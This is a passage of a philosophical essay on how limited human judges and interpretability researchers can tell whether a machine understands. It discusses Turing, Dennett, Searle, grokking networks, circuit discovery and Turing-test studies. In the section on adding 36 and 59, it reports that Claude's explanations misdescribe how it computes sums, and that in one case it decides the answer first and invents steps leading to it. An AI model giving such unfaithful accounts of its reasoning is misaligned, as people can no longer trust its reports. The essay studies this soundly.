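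Shlomo Danziger gives society a larger role than Proudfoot does. In his view, Turing thought that machines would count as intelligent once society came to see them that way. This reading is hard to reconcile with Turing's remark that it would be absurd to settle the question by a Gallup poll. Proudfoot's version at least specifies whose response matters and under what conditions, so that one person's whim can't make a machine intelligent.

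The comparison with colour is imperfect, because a physicist who learns all about light still sees a tomato as red, while by Turing's own account a judge who learns a machine's rules may stop seeing it as intelligent. This is presumably why the average interrogator must not be an expert on machines, but it is odd to count a judge's ignorance among the normal conditions. The average interrogator's knowledge also changes over time. A chatbot might fool people who have never used one and fail with people who use them every day, and it is hard to believe that the first group's inexperience would be enough to make it intelligent. So Proudfoot may well be right about what Turing meant even if Turing was wrong about intelligence.

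### The Martians and the stockbroker

If finding out the rules removes the appearance of intelligence, a judge who knew all the rules might see no intelligence anywhere. Dennett considered such judges in "True Believers" (1981), in response to a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined Martians far cleverer than us who know the position of every particle and can calculate what each will do. They can predict everything people do without supposing that people believe, want or understand anything. Dennett asked whether they would be missing something.

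Dennett thought there was a fact for the judge to find. Suppose Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They predict the exact movements of his finger on the telephone dial and the vibrations of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements and words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern.

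*Real Patterns* explains what "really there" means. Dennett prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In the underlying design, each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars. Each frame has a different arrangement of wrong dots, and some have many more than others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the frame is nearly perfect, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions makes a shorter message. Ten bits are enough to locate an exception, so nine wrong dots add only about ninety bits. If half the dots are wrong at random, describing the bars doesn't shorten the message. In Dennett's view, a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

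That last clause matters if a quarter of the dots are wrong. Listing the 225 exceptions at ten bits each would take 2,250 bits, far more than the 900 for the whole frame, so a judge might conclude that there was no pattern. But a more efficient code needs only about 730 bits for the exceptions, so the bars pass Dennett's test even if the judge has never heard of it.

He then turned to Conway's Game of Life, the grid of cells whose gliders appeared in the last section. Engineers could in principle arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. Dennett took his figures from a design for a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer, which would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre across, the screen would be three kilometres wide. Someone working out the next move from the rule for single cells would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred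 thousand steps. That is roughly 10¹⁸ updates, or about thirty billion years at one a second. But someone who realises that the thing is playing chess can probably predict the next move within minutes by looking for white's best one.

In this second method, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, you treat something as an agent with beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do what makes sense given them. People constantly do this with each other. You can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, but it would be hopeless to make that prediction by tracing light from the brick to his eye and signals from his eye to his muscles.

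The stance sometimes gives the wrong prediction, because the chess program may play badly or a stray glider may break it. Calculating cell by cell never gives a wrong prediction, but it would take too long for any human judge to do.

So limited judges need the idea of understanding, while the Martians could do without it, at least for prediction, but this doesn't show that understanding is an illusion produced by our limits. An accountant who remembered every transaction perfectly wouldn't need a monthly total, but the total would still be correct. The Martians could also discover the pattern if they looked for it, by calculating what would have happened if the stockbroker had used other words. Hayek thought that people would always need mental terms because of their limits. Dennett can agree and add that the patterns those terms describe don't depend on anyone needing the terms.

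The choice between patterns does depend on the judge. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who describe the same woman's beliefs differently. Both descriptions predict her behavior well, but they fail on different occasions. One observer might predict that she will order the steak and the other the lobster. If neither description does better in the long run, Dennett thinks no deeper fact settles which of them gives her real beliefs. Two judges could then disagree about what she understands without either being mistaken.

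Plus and quus both describe Jones's past answers far more briefly than a list does, which might seem to help Kripke's sceptic. But if prediction is the test, a judge can ask Jones for 68 plus 57 and see which description predicts his answer. If quus differs from plus only for numbers that nobody can reach, no such test can distinguish them, but plus is still the shorter description. Kripke would say that this doesn't show what Jones *ought* to answer. Dennett's account was never meant to show that, and it is not obvious that a judge of understanding needs to know it.

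### Useful attributions

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to chatbots. They argue that "real" understanding is something people attribute to one another on the basis of behaviour, because it makes complicated creatures easier to predict and deal with. They recommend asking when it is reasonable to attribute understanding to a language model, rather than whether the model really has it. Users already ask a model whether it knows how to do something, or explain an error by saying that it has confused two things. Such talk is often more practical than a description of the model's internal calculations. For landing a rover on Mars, by contrast, engineers do better with physics.

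They add that different groups want different things from an attribution. A scientist may also want it to fit other accepted theories, including theories of how mental states relate to the brain, and so may reasonably refuse to say that a model understands even if an ordinary user would say it does.

Part of van Dijk and colleagues' case is that if a Chinese speaker secretly replaced the man in Searle's room, people outside would notice no difference. That is true, but there could still be a difference that they can't detect. Van Dijk and colleagues also take a very broad view of what makes an attribution valuable, including the consolation that someone might get from a chatbot that imitates a dead relative. But a belief can be consoling and false. Dennett has a stricter standard, because he wants predictions that would win bets. He observes that astrologers also find patterns everywhere,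 but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others".

### Searle's thirsty lawn

Searle thought all such accounts leave out the main thing. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared saying that he is thirsty with saying that his lawn is thirsty. The second is a useful way of saying that the lawn needs water, and it helps to predict that the grass will turn brown. But the lawn feels no thirst, and Searle called its apparent mental state "as-if" intentionality. A machine's understanding might also be of this kind, even if attributing understanding to it worked well.

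Searle also distinguished features that depend on observers from features that don't. A piece of paper is money only because people treat it as money, but a mountain has its mass whatever anyone thinks. He held that understanding, like mass, doesn't depend on observers. He argued that treating something as money, or as a thinker, is itself a mental act. If every mind existed only because some observer attributed it, that observer's mind would need another observer, and so on without end.

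The argument works against anyone who holds that understanding consists only of attributions, as van Dijk and colleagues sometimes seem to. It has less force against Proudfoot's reading, which gives a sufficient condition for computers and assumes that the interrogators have minds. It also doesn't apply to Dennett's main claim, because his patterns don't depend on an actual observer. Dennett does have difficulty with the lawn. He can say that "thirsty" adds almost nothing to a plain description of how grass responds to water, whereas no plain description could replace what people say about the stockbroker. But that makes the difference between the lawn and the stockbroker one of degree, and Searle thought it was a difference in kind.

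Kripke's sceptic is more dangerous to Searle, because the sceptic would ask what makes it true that even an English speaker means hamburger by "hamburger". In "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987), Searle answered a related argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine by appealing to his own case. He knows that when he says "rabbit" he means a rabbit, and not an undetached part of one, so any theory on which there is no difference must be wrong. Most people will find this convincing about themselves, but Kripke's sceptic can accept that Jones feels sure and still ask what her sureness is about. Searle's answer seems to be that meaning something is a basic fact with no further explanation. He may be right, but a judge can't use such a fact to find out about anyone else.

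### What the verdict is worth

Suppose a questioner spends an hour with a chatbot. She checks forty sums and asks it to explain some of them. She concludes that it understands addition.

If what a system means depends on its dispositions, her forty sums are a sample of the answers it would give. More questions would improve the sample, and a judge with unlimited time would do better than she does, at least until the numbers became too long for the machine.

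On Kripke's sceptical solution, a limited judge is entitled to conclude that a machine is adding if its answers agree with hers and any mistakes aren't bizarre. A judge with unlimited access to the machine's workings couldn't tell her that she had overlooked the fact that made it addition, because on this view there is no such fact. But another questioner could still show that she had stopped testing too early, by finding a sum to which the machine wrongly answers 5.

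On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, the observer's limits make her a better judge. The responses that matter are those of average interrogators, and an engineer who knew how the chatbot worked would be less suitable. One hour with one person proves little, and she would also have to talk to a human rival and cover much more than sums. But if the machine kept appearing intelligent to enough such people in the full game, nothing found inside it could overturn the result.

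For Dennett, the judge has in effect predicted how the chatbot will behave, and she will find out how good the prediction was when she relies on the chatbot for something new. A judge with more time might find a description that fails less often, but it would be worth having only if it were still simple enough for her to use.

If Searle is right, the judge may know a good deal about the chatbot's sums without knowing whether it grasps what a number is. No amount of further questioning would change that, because she couldn't learn anything about the chatbot's causal powers from its answers.

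## A researcher who opens a neural network

The questioner who spent an hour with a chatbot had only its answers to go on. A researcher with a copy of the network can see every parameter and every number the network computes on the way to an answer. She can also stop the calculation partway, change one of those numbers and let it continue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to try to work out what method a trained network has learnt. More access alone may not help much, though, because Searle's operator also had all the parts in front of him and could not understand them.

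### A clock with 113 hours

Opening a network does help if it is small enough. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind most chatbots) to add numbers modulo 113. Sums modulo 113 wrap around like hours on a clock, with 0 following 112, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The networks trained on about 3,830 of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers, or 30 per cent, and never saw the answers to the rest.

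A lookup table could do this task, since all 12,769 answers fit into about eleven kilobytes. The main network has more than 200,000 parameters, which is more than enough to store the table. So even if the network got every answer right, that wouldn't show it had compressed the answers at all.

At first the network memorised. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy climbed to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking". According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, one of them discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run. Anyone who had tested the network only on the training pairs would have missed the change, because it answered those correctly both before and after.

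The inner workings had changed completely. Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network treats numbers as angles. In its simplest form, the method goes like this:

1. Place each number on a circle, with 360/113 (about 3.19) degrees between neighbours. 100 sits at 318.6 degrees and 50 at 159.3. The network stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle.
2. Combine the coordinates to get those of the two angles added together, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Here the angles add up to 477.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 117.9.
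3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its own position and that direction. 37 sits at 117.9 degrees, so the angle is zero and it gets the top score of 1.

One circle isn't quite enough, because 38 is only 3.19 degrees from the right answer and scores 0.998. The main network therefore uses five circles, which place neighbouring numbers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart instead of one. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and 38 scores about −2.

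Such a pattern is easy to read into a mass of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues tested it by altering the network. In the layer that does much of the computation, they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas. Accuracy did not change, and the loss, a measure of error that also takes account of confidence, rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five frequencies (their term for the step sizes) from the output made performance markedly worse. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, which suggests that what their description left out was mostly noise.

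They could also follow the method as it developed. For the first 1,400 passes, deleting the five frequencies did little harm to the answers on the training pairs, as one would expect if the network had memorised them. From then until about pass 9,400, the same deletion did more and more harm, so the network was coming to depend on the angles, though its accuracy on unseen pairs was still very poor. Training steadily pushed the parameters towards small values, which favoured the angles because they need less weight than memorised answers. In the last phase, up to about pass 14,000, the network lost most of what it had memorised and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply.

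A researcher examining the network's internals could therefore have detected the general method thousands of passes before the network answered a new question correctly. But she would have needed to know which frequencies to watch, and Nanda and colleagues knew that only because they had already studied the finished network. They say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come.

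This is about as good a case of understanding in the structural sense as anyone could hope for. The network gets its answers from the fact that the numbers go round in a circle, and a person can check this. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in a different kind of network, one that adds pictures of numbers. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) points out that multiplication modulo 113 has the same circular structure once zero is set aside, because the other 112 numbers can be arranged in a circle so that multiplying means moving round it.

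### Slices of pizza

A network can add on a clock without adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. In one, the attention mechanism, which controls how information from different parts of the input gets mixed, worked normally. This network added angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. In the other network, they fixed the mixture in advance. It also arranged the numbers in circles, but then used a different method to add them.

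An ordinary clock face shows how this second method, the Pizza, works. Take two numbers that add up to 4, such as 1 and 3, and mark the point halfway between them. From the center of the clock, it lies in the direction of 2. So does the midpoint of 12 and 4, which also make 4 on a clock. The numbers 10 and 6 make 4 too, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Every pair that makes 4 has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8, while pairs that make 10 have theirs on the line from 5 to 11. The network can therefore add two numbers by averaging their positions and finding which line the result is nearest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls into.

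The method fails for opposite numbers such as 5 and 11, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and the network's answers for them are less certain. Using several circles helps because numbers that are nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. The network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

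A questioner who saw only the answers might never discover which network she was talking to, because two networks that add perfectly modulo 59 give the same answer for every input. Plus and quus differ for some inputs, even if nobody ever adds numbers that large. The questioner would do better if she could also see the score each network gives each possible answer, because in the Pizza network those scores depend on how far apart the two input numbers are.

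A researcher who looks inside the network can also go wrong. Suppose she has read about the Clock and checks whether its formula fits the Pizza network. Zhong and colleagues did this for single circles and found that the formula accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. She might well be satisfied with that if she hadn't thought of the Pizza formula, which accounted for 99 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and others whose numbers weren't arranged in circles.

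Both the Clock and the Pizza exploit the circular structure of the task, so someone judging structural understanding could credit both networks with it without knowing which algorithm each one uses. The difference matters for predicting where a network will be weak. Without its extra circles, the Pizza network would fail on nearly opposite numbers, while the Clock network would not.

One network can also fit several explanations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Méloux and co-authors from the same year that many algorithms can be aligned to the same neural network. For example, a tiny network might output yes if exactly one of two switches is up. Inside it, one unit comes on if at least one switch is up, and a second comes on if both are. One researcher might say the network checks whether at least one switch is up and whether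 both are, and outputs yes if only the first is true. Another might say it counts the switches that are up, using each active unit as a tally mark, and outputs yes if there is exactly one mark.

Both descriptions are right for all four settings of the switches. If someone forces the second unit on while only one switch is up, both predict that the answer will change to no. They disagree only if she forces the second unit on and the first off, so that there is one mark but the first question is false. No setting of the switches produces that state. It seems to matter little which researcher is right, because they agree about what the network has captured. Rival explanations are a more serious problem if they differ on whether a network has a particular structure.

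### Adding 36 and 59

Large language models also do arithmetic, but nobody has worked out how an entire model works. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about research at the AI company Anthropic, says that a model's strategies "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anthropic hopes that studying a model's internal workings will show whether it deserves trust.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to follow individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. They looked for internal features that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6, and at how each feature influenced later ones.

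When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers found two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that its last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but a sum between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 must be 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That method would work for 36 and 59, but it doesn't match what the researchers saw. This is probably because the model learnt to explain sums from people's written explanations, and learnt to do sums separately, by whatever method gave the right next word. Similarly, Copeland's fielder might explain catching sensibly without knowing what his brain does when he catches a ball.

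This could mislead the questioner outside. The first of Queloz and Beckmann's five signs of understanding is a short explanation that states the principle, and here the model would give one while using some other procedure. A system that can state the school method correctly has learnt something about addition, but its explanation isn't evidence of how it adds. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a worse case, in which Claude decides what number a calculation should end up at and then works out steps that lead there.

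It is less clear than it was for the small network whether the two paths amount to structural understanding of addition. The last-digit path resembles the table of a hundred single-digit sums in Levesque's pamphlet, and it works for any numbers that end in those digits. The rough estimate is harder to assess from one sum, because the range of numbers it works for matters. A judge would want to know how the model handles six-digit numbers, and whether it uses the same features for them.

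She may not find out, because this kind of tracing often fails. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only a minority of the prompts they tried. Their findings therefore cover only the computations they could make sense of, which may be unusually tidy.

### The search for a circuit

Better tools may raise that share, but part of the difficulty is mathematical. Researchers often hope that a small part of a network, called a circuit, is responsible for a given ability. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find such a circuit.

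In one version of the problem, the researcher has a network and a single input. She wants to know whether some set of, say, twenty neurons would give the same output if she removed all the others. She can quickly check any particular set by running it. But the layer that Nanda and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, which form 2⁵¹² subsets, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A fast method for every case would therefore also give fast methods for many other problems, which computer scientists have failed to find for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

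If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still. Even checking a proposed circuit is then difficult, because she can't run it on every input. Adolfi and colleagues use this gap to explain what other researchers call interpretability illusions, in which a circuit behaves just like the network on the tested inputs but quite differently on others.

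Finding a circuit is no easier in general for networks with few layers. Accepting a circuit that is nearly as small as possible, or a method that usually succeeds, doesn't make the task easy either, at least under the five definitions of "nearly" and "usually" that Adolfi and colleagues considered.

Opening the case with a screwdriver was enough to defeat the combination lock, but the researcher can already see inside the network. Like the shopper with the long bill, the researcher has enough evidence but too little computing power, and a perfect memory wouldn't change that.

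She can settle for what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is enough to produce the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. To find one, she can take out neurons one by one until the output changes, then put the last one back. This is quick, and the restored neuron gives her a definite place to intervene. But the circuit may contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing, and she won't know which they are. Adolfi and colleagues think a well-known automated method, which strips out components whose removal makes little difference, mostly finds circuits of this kind. She can also easily find neurons that respond to one concept and not to another if she supplies examples of both.

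These results concern the worst case. A trained network might be organised in a way that makes its circuits easy to find, although Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against it. A researcher can also start from a guess instead of searching blindly. Nanda and colleagues noticed waves in the numbers, guessed at a method that would produce them and tested the guess. The complexity results don't rule this out for larger networks, but it depends on somebody guessing the right method.

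### A map that fits anything

A researcher who starts with a guess about how a network works needs a way to test it. In an example from Sutter and colleagues, a language model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The model might do this by noting whether the giver is the first or the second of the two friends, and then naming the other. To test this guess, the researcher runs the model on two sentences, one where the giver is the first friend and one where the giver is the second. She takes the part of the model's internal state that she thinks records this order and copies it from one run into the other. If the model then switches to the other name, as the method predicts, her guess passes this test.

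The record may, however, be spread over thousands of neurons, so she first needs a map that translates their activity into the terms of her method. Most researchers have allowed only linear maps, which amount to looking at the activity from a different angle. But there is good evidence that networks sometimes store information in more complicated ways, so a more flexible map seems better.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the maps can be arbitrarily flexible, the test can't show which method a network uses. Under a few fairly weak assumptions, any method that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that the network's internal state still contains enough information to tell its inputs apart, and that every possible output has an internal state that would produce it. The map can then, in effect, recover the original sentence from the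 state, calculate what the method would do next and pick a state that makes the network give that output.

Their experiments went further than the theorem. They took language models whose parameters were still random, and which were therefore useless, and trained a flexible map to match them to the method for naming the right friend. The transplants succeeded 100 per cent of the time. They also matched the method, though less well, to two small, fully trained models that still couldn't do the task. One larger model began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 steps of training, but a sufficiently flexible map matched it to the method at every stage, including before training.

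Linear maps gave much more sensible results. They came close to a perfect match only when the larger model had finished training, and the match improved roughly as the model did. This is a good reason to prefer simple maps, but it doesn't prove that the model stores information linearly, and a researcher who uses only simple maps will miss anything stored in another way. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the maps should be.

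They note that their theorem establishes only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In one of their experiments, even the flexible maps reached only about 50 per cent, apparently because they were still not powerful enough. So researchers can reject some matches by testing them on new inputs, though the random models passed such a test too.

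The result shows that a judgment about structure depends heavily on how much of the translation the observer supplies. The same problem came up with Searle's stomach example. In 1990 he made the related complaint that, on a loose enough definition of computation, the wall behind him was running a word processor. The small addition network is a much better case than the wall, because Nanda and colleagues needed almost no translation beyond sines and cosines, and their description predicted what would happen when they removed parts of the network's computation.

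### Tiers and voices

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, draws on findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it has formed features that bring together different appearances of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it has also linked features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and updates them as things change. It has principled understanding if it no longer relies on memorised facts but has learned a compact circuit that connects them.

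Their main example of the first tier is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to photographs of the bridge and to descriptions of it in many languages, and responded strongly to nothing else. Researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model had previously answered that it was an artificial intelligence and had none, but it now replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

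Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who says that none of this makes the feature *about* the bridge. The sceptic argues that any system that predicts text about bridges efficiently will contain something that varies with them, just as mercury in a thermometer varies with the weather. They answer that the feature also has a causal role, as the steering experiment shows, and that the model uses it to get things right. They add that the feature can, in a sense, be misapplied, as it was when the model described itself. On one theory of representation, an internal state has a function if a selection process preserved it for what it does, and training is such a process. This seems enough for a working notion of representation, though the sceptic may fairly reply that it is enough only for someone who already accepts that theory.

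The addition network fits the description of the third tier almost word for word, because it replaced memorised answers with a compact circuit. But it handles only 113 symbols and an equals sign, so one could instead say that it has a principle with hardly anything to apply it to. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) rightly calls its method clever, but a system can use a method this clever and still be unable to count three apples.

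In a newer paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) have become more cautious about asking what a whole model understands. They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a fresh panel arrives, reads some of the notes on a table, adds its own and leaves. Some jurors have real expertise. Others judge witnesses by their manner, or count how often a name comes up. Nobody presides, and if one group had stayed home, another would have covered for it, but the jury still reaches a single verdict. In a language model, the panels are layers of mechanisms, and the table is a running record that each layer reads and adds to.

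Queloz and Beckmann say that we can usually infer one of a person's abilities from another. Someone who explains a disease well can probably also predict its course, and someone who can't explain it probably doesn't understand it. They think this inference is unsafe for language models, because different mechanisms may produce the explanation and the prediction. The sum of 36 and 59 illustrates their point. A model may reach a good answer through many mechanisms, none of which deserves much credit, or give a bad one because other mechanisms overrode a sound procedure.

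Queloz and Beckmann acknowledge that human brains also do many things at once, but they reply that people have learnt to coordinate themselves well enough for the ordinary inferences to work in practice. That is plausible, though teachers often meet students who can recite an explanation they cannot use.

Some critics of AI hold that nobody should describe a language model as understanding anything, because it only multiplies matrices or matches patterns. Queloz and Beckmann answer with the case of a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling patient and must decide whether to trust its diagnosis. The model multiplies matrices whether its diagnosis is brilliant or absurd, so that description doesn't help her. She can't judge the diagnosis from the model's score of 95 per cent on a medical test either, because this patient is unusual. She could look at how the model did on similar patients,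 but which patients are similar depends on what the disease is, and that is what she wants to know. She needs to know whether the model follows the causes of disease or only the surface of medical language, and they argue that this is a question about understanding, even if she doesn't use the word.

The argument works well against anyone who thinks the distinction is useless. But a critic could accept the distinction and still argue that "understanding" is the wrong name for it, because the word suggests much more than a well-organised process. Queloz and Beckmann partly agree, since they want to adapt the concept for these systems. They propose that a model understands if it has sound circuitry for the task, it uses that circuitry reliably and correctly, and that circuitry controls the output.

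This is a demanding standard for a judge with limited means. She has to find the circuitry, which Adolfi and colleagues have shown can be very hard, and then show that it produced the answer. The obvious test is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. But if other mechanisms can take over, the answer may stay the same even though the circuitry had been producing it, so robust systems are hard to examine by removing parts. The doctor can do none of this in her surgery. She would have to rely on researchers who had studied the same model, and she would need some reason to think that her patient resembled the cases they had studied.

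### The operator's notebook

If Searle's operator ran the small addition network by hand, he would do a few hundred thousand multiplications for each sum. He might work for years without seeing any sign of a circle, and the forgetful operator would have no chance of seeing one.

Nanda and colleagues had the same numbers as the operator, but they recorded and plotted each neuron's activity for all 12,769 pairs, whereas the operator sees one value at a time. They replaced thousands of parameters with a few formulas that a person can hold in mind. They also broke the network on purpose to see whether it failed where they predicted, whereas the operator must follow the rules exactly as he finds them. This work required notes, a computer and freedom to experiment, but not an exceptional memory. An operator with the same resources could have made the same discovery.

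For a network of that size, the operator's difficulty was practical, and the researcher has solved it. She can say that the network captures the circular structure of the task, and anyone who doubts her can repeat the tests. She has solved much less of the difficulty for a large language model. She can establish that one feature matters for one kind of answer, or follow one sum through the network, but she cannot yet combine such findings into an account of what the model understands about medicine. In that respect, she is still fairly close to the operator's position. The proofs about circuits suggest that some of the difficulty will remain however good her notes are.

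On Searle's view, none of it bears on whether the network grasps what a number is. The addition network provides a precise example of why he might say so. If she doubles every number on the 113-hour clock, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is still right. Sums that go past the end of the clock also stay right, so 100 + 50 = 37 becomes 87 + 100 = 74. This works for all 12,769 sums, whether she doubles the numbers, triples them, or multiplies them by any other whole number from 1 to 112.

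There are therefore 112 ways to match the network's symbols to numbers so that every answer is correct. The symbol the researcher reads as 5 could equally well stand for 10, if she doubled all the other numbers too. The circles don't show which matching is right, because relabelling only changes which frequencies she would report. She knows the symbol means 5 because she, or whoever set up the training, decided that it would. In Searle's terms, the meaning belongs to the people who interpret the network.

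Searle's critics can reply that a symbol for 5 could equally stand for 10 only because it has so few connections to other things. If it also had to fit the fingers on a hand, the price of a bus ticket and the days of the working week, it could not so easily stand for 10. Large models have learnt many such connections, and the Golden Gate feature also responds to photographs. Each connection rules out more of the alternative readings, until perhaps only one is left. Searle's answer to the robot with sensors was that more inputs are only more symbols. He would accept a researcher's evidence that a feature responds to pictures of a bridge and causes the model to talk about a bridge, and still deny that the model understands.

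## Human judges and their limits

The researcher who worked out how the small addition network functions had a computer, notes and plenty of time, but someone casually asking a chatbot a few questions has to rely on memory. Psychologists have measured how much people can hold in mind, and other researchers have tested how well people predict a simple model's output, identify a machine in conversation and recognise machine-written text.

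### Four things at once

In 1956 George Miller, the psychologist whose count of English sentences Block borrowed, summarised evidence that people can hold about seven chunks in short-term memory. A chunk is anything a person already knows as a unit. Most people would struggle to repeat the digits 106617891945 after hearing them once, but someone who recognises the years 1066, 1789 and 1945 needs to remember only three chunks. Nelson Cowan argued in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate, and that the real limit is three to five. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a shorter review, gives the same range for young adults.

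A judge who knows the subject can remember more within the limit, because each chunk can hold more information. A mechanic who hears a rattle remembers "loose heat shield", while a novice has to remember the pitch, the engine speed and when the noise stopped. The operator in the Chinese room lacks this advantage because he doesn't know what the numbers he handles mean.

A judge often has to see how several things depend on one another, which is harder than remembering them. Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave thirty academics and graduate students, all used to reading such data, bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and asked them to complete a sentence to match each graph. A graph of a two-way interaction might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot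 cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, that difference in strength would also depend on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing.

Each extra variable doubles the number of bars, from four in a two-way problem to 32 in a five-way one. To check that the number of bars alone wasn't causing the difficulty, Halford and his colleagues compared a three-way problem with two two-way problems that together had the same number of bars. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three-way and four-way problems, and participants did no better than chance on a five-way problem. People said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back," Halford recalls in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005).

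Halford goes too far when he adds there that people wouldn't be able to understand a world with five dimensions, since mathematicians routinely work with more than five on paper. Working on paper would have helped his participants too. They could have subtracted the bars in pairs, then subtracted the results in pairs, and so on. After 31 subtractions they would have had a single number showing whether there was a five-way interaction.

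His more useful point is the practical warning that an overloaded person may make the wrong decision by switching to a simpler version of the task that leaves something out. His participants at least became less confident as the problems got harder, which not all judges do.

### A formula in plain sight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied judges who could see exactly how a system worked. The system was a formula for the price of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. It multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added the results. Each bathroom, for example, added $350,000.

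The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited online in the United States. Some had a model that predicted apartment prices from two inputs, bathrooms and floor area. Others had one with eight inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of each group could see the model's formula and half saw only its predictions, while a further group had no model. After practising on ten apartments, the participants with a model guessed what it would predict for twelve more. They then saw each prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. For the ordinary apartments, the two models gave the same rounded predictions, so only the presentation differed.

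People who could see the two-input formula predicted its outputs best. Those who could see the eight-input formula did worst, even though they had enough information to calculate each output almost exactly, and people who had seen only that formula's outputs did better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 new participants.

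The formula also ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see that it added $350,000 for each bathroom had good reason to be suspicious, but on average they corrected the mistake less than those who saw only the prediction. A later experiment supported information overload as the explanation. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

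The participants were members of the public paid a flat fee, with little incentive to do the sums, and a surveyor with a spreadsheet would surely have done better. Still, the formula had at most eight inputs and no hidden steps. If seeing such a simple rule can make people worse at noticing where it goes wrong, they are unlikely to gain much from seeing a page of a language model's parameters. Directing participants' attention to the right case did help. Committing to an answer first may also help. In a version where people estimated every price before they saw the model, those who could see the formula were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments.

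### Five minutes with a stranger

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* describes a public version of the test that the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran online in 2023. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 per cent of its games when it had the best set of instructions. They took ELIZA, a key-word program from the 1960s, for a human in 22 per cent. They judged real people to be human only 66 per cent of the time, so they mistook about one person in three for a machine.

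In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) reported a more controlled experiment with five-minute conversations. Judges said GPT-4 was human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA and 67 per cent for people. The title is a little too strong, since judges said "human" noticeably more often when they were talking to a person.

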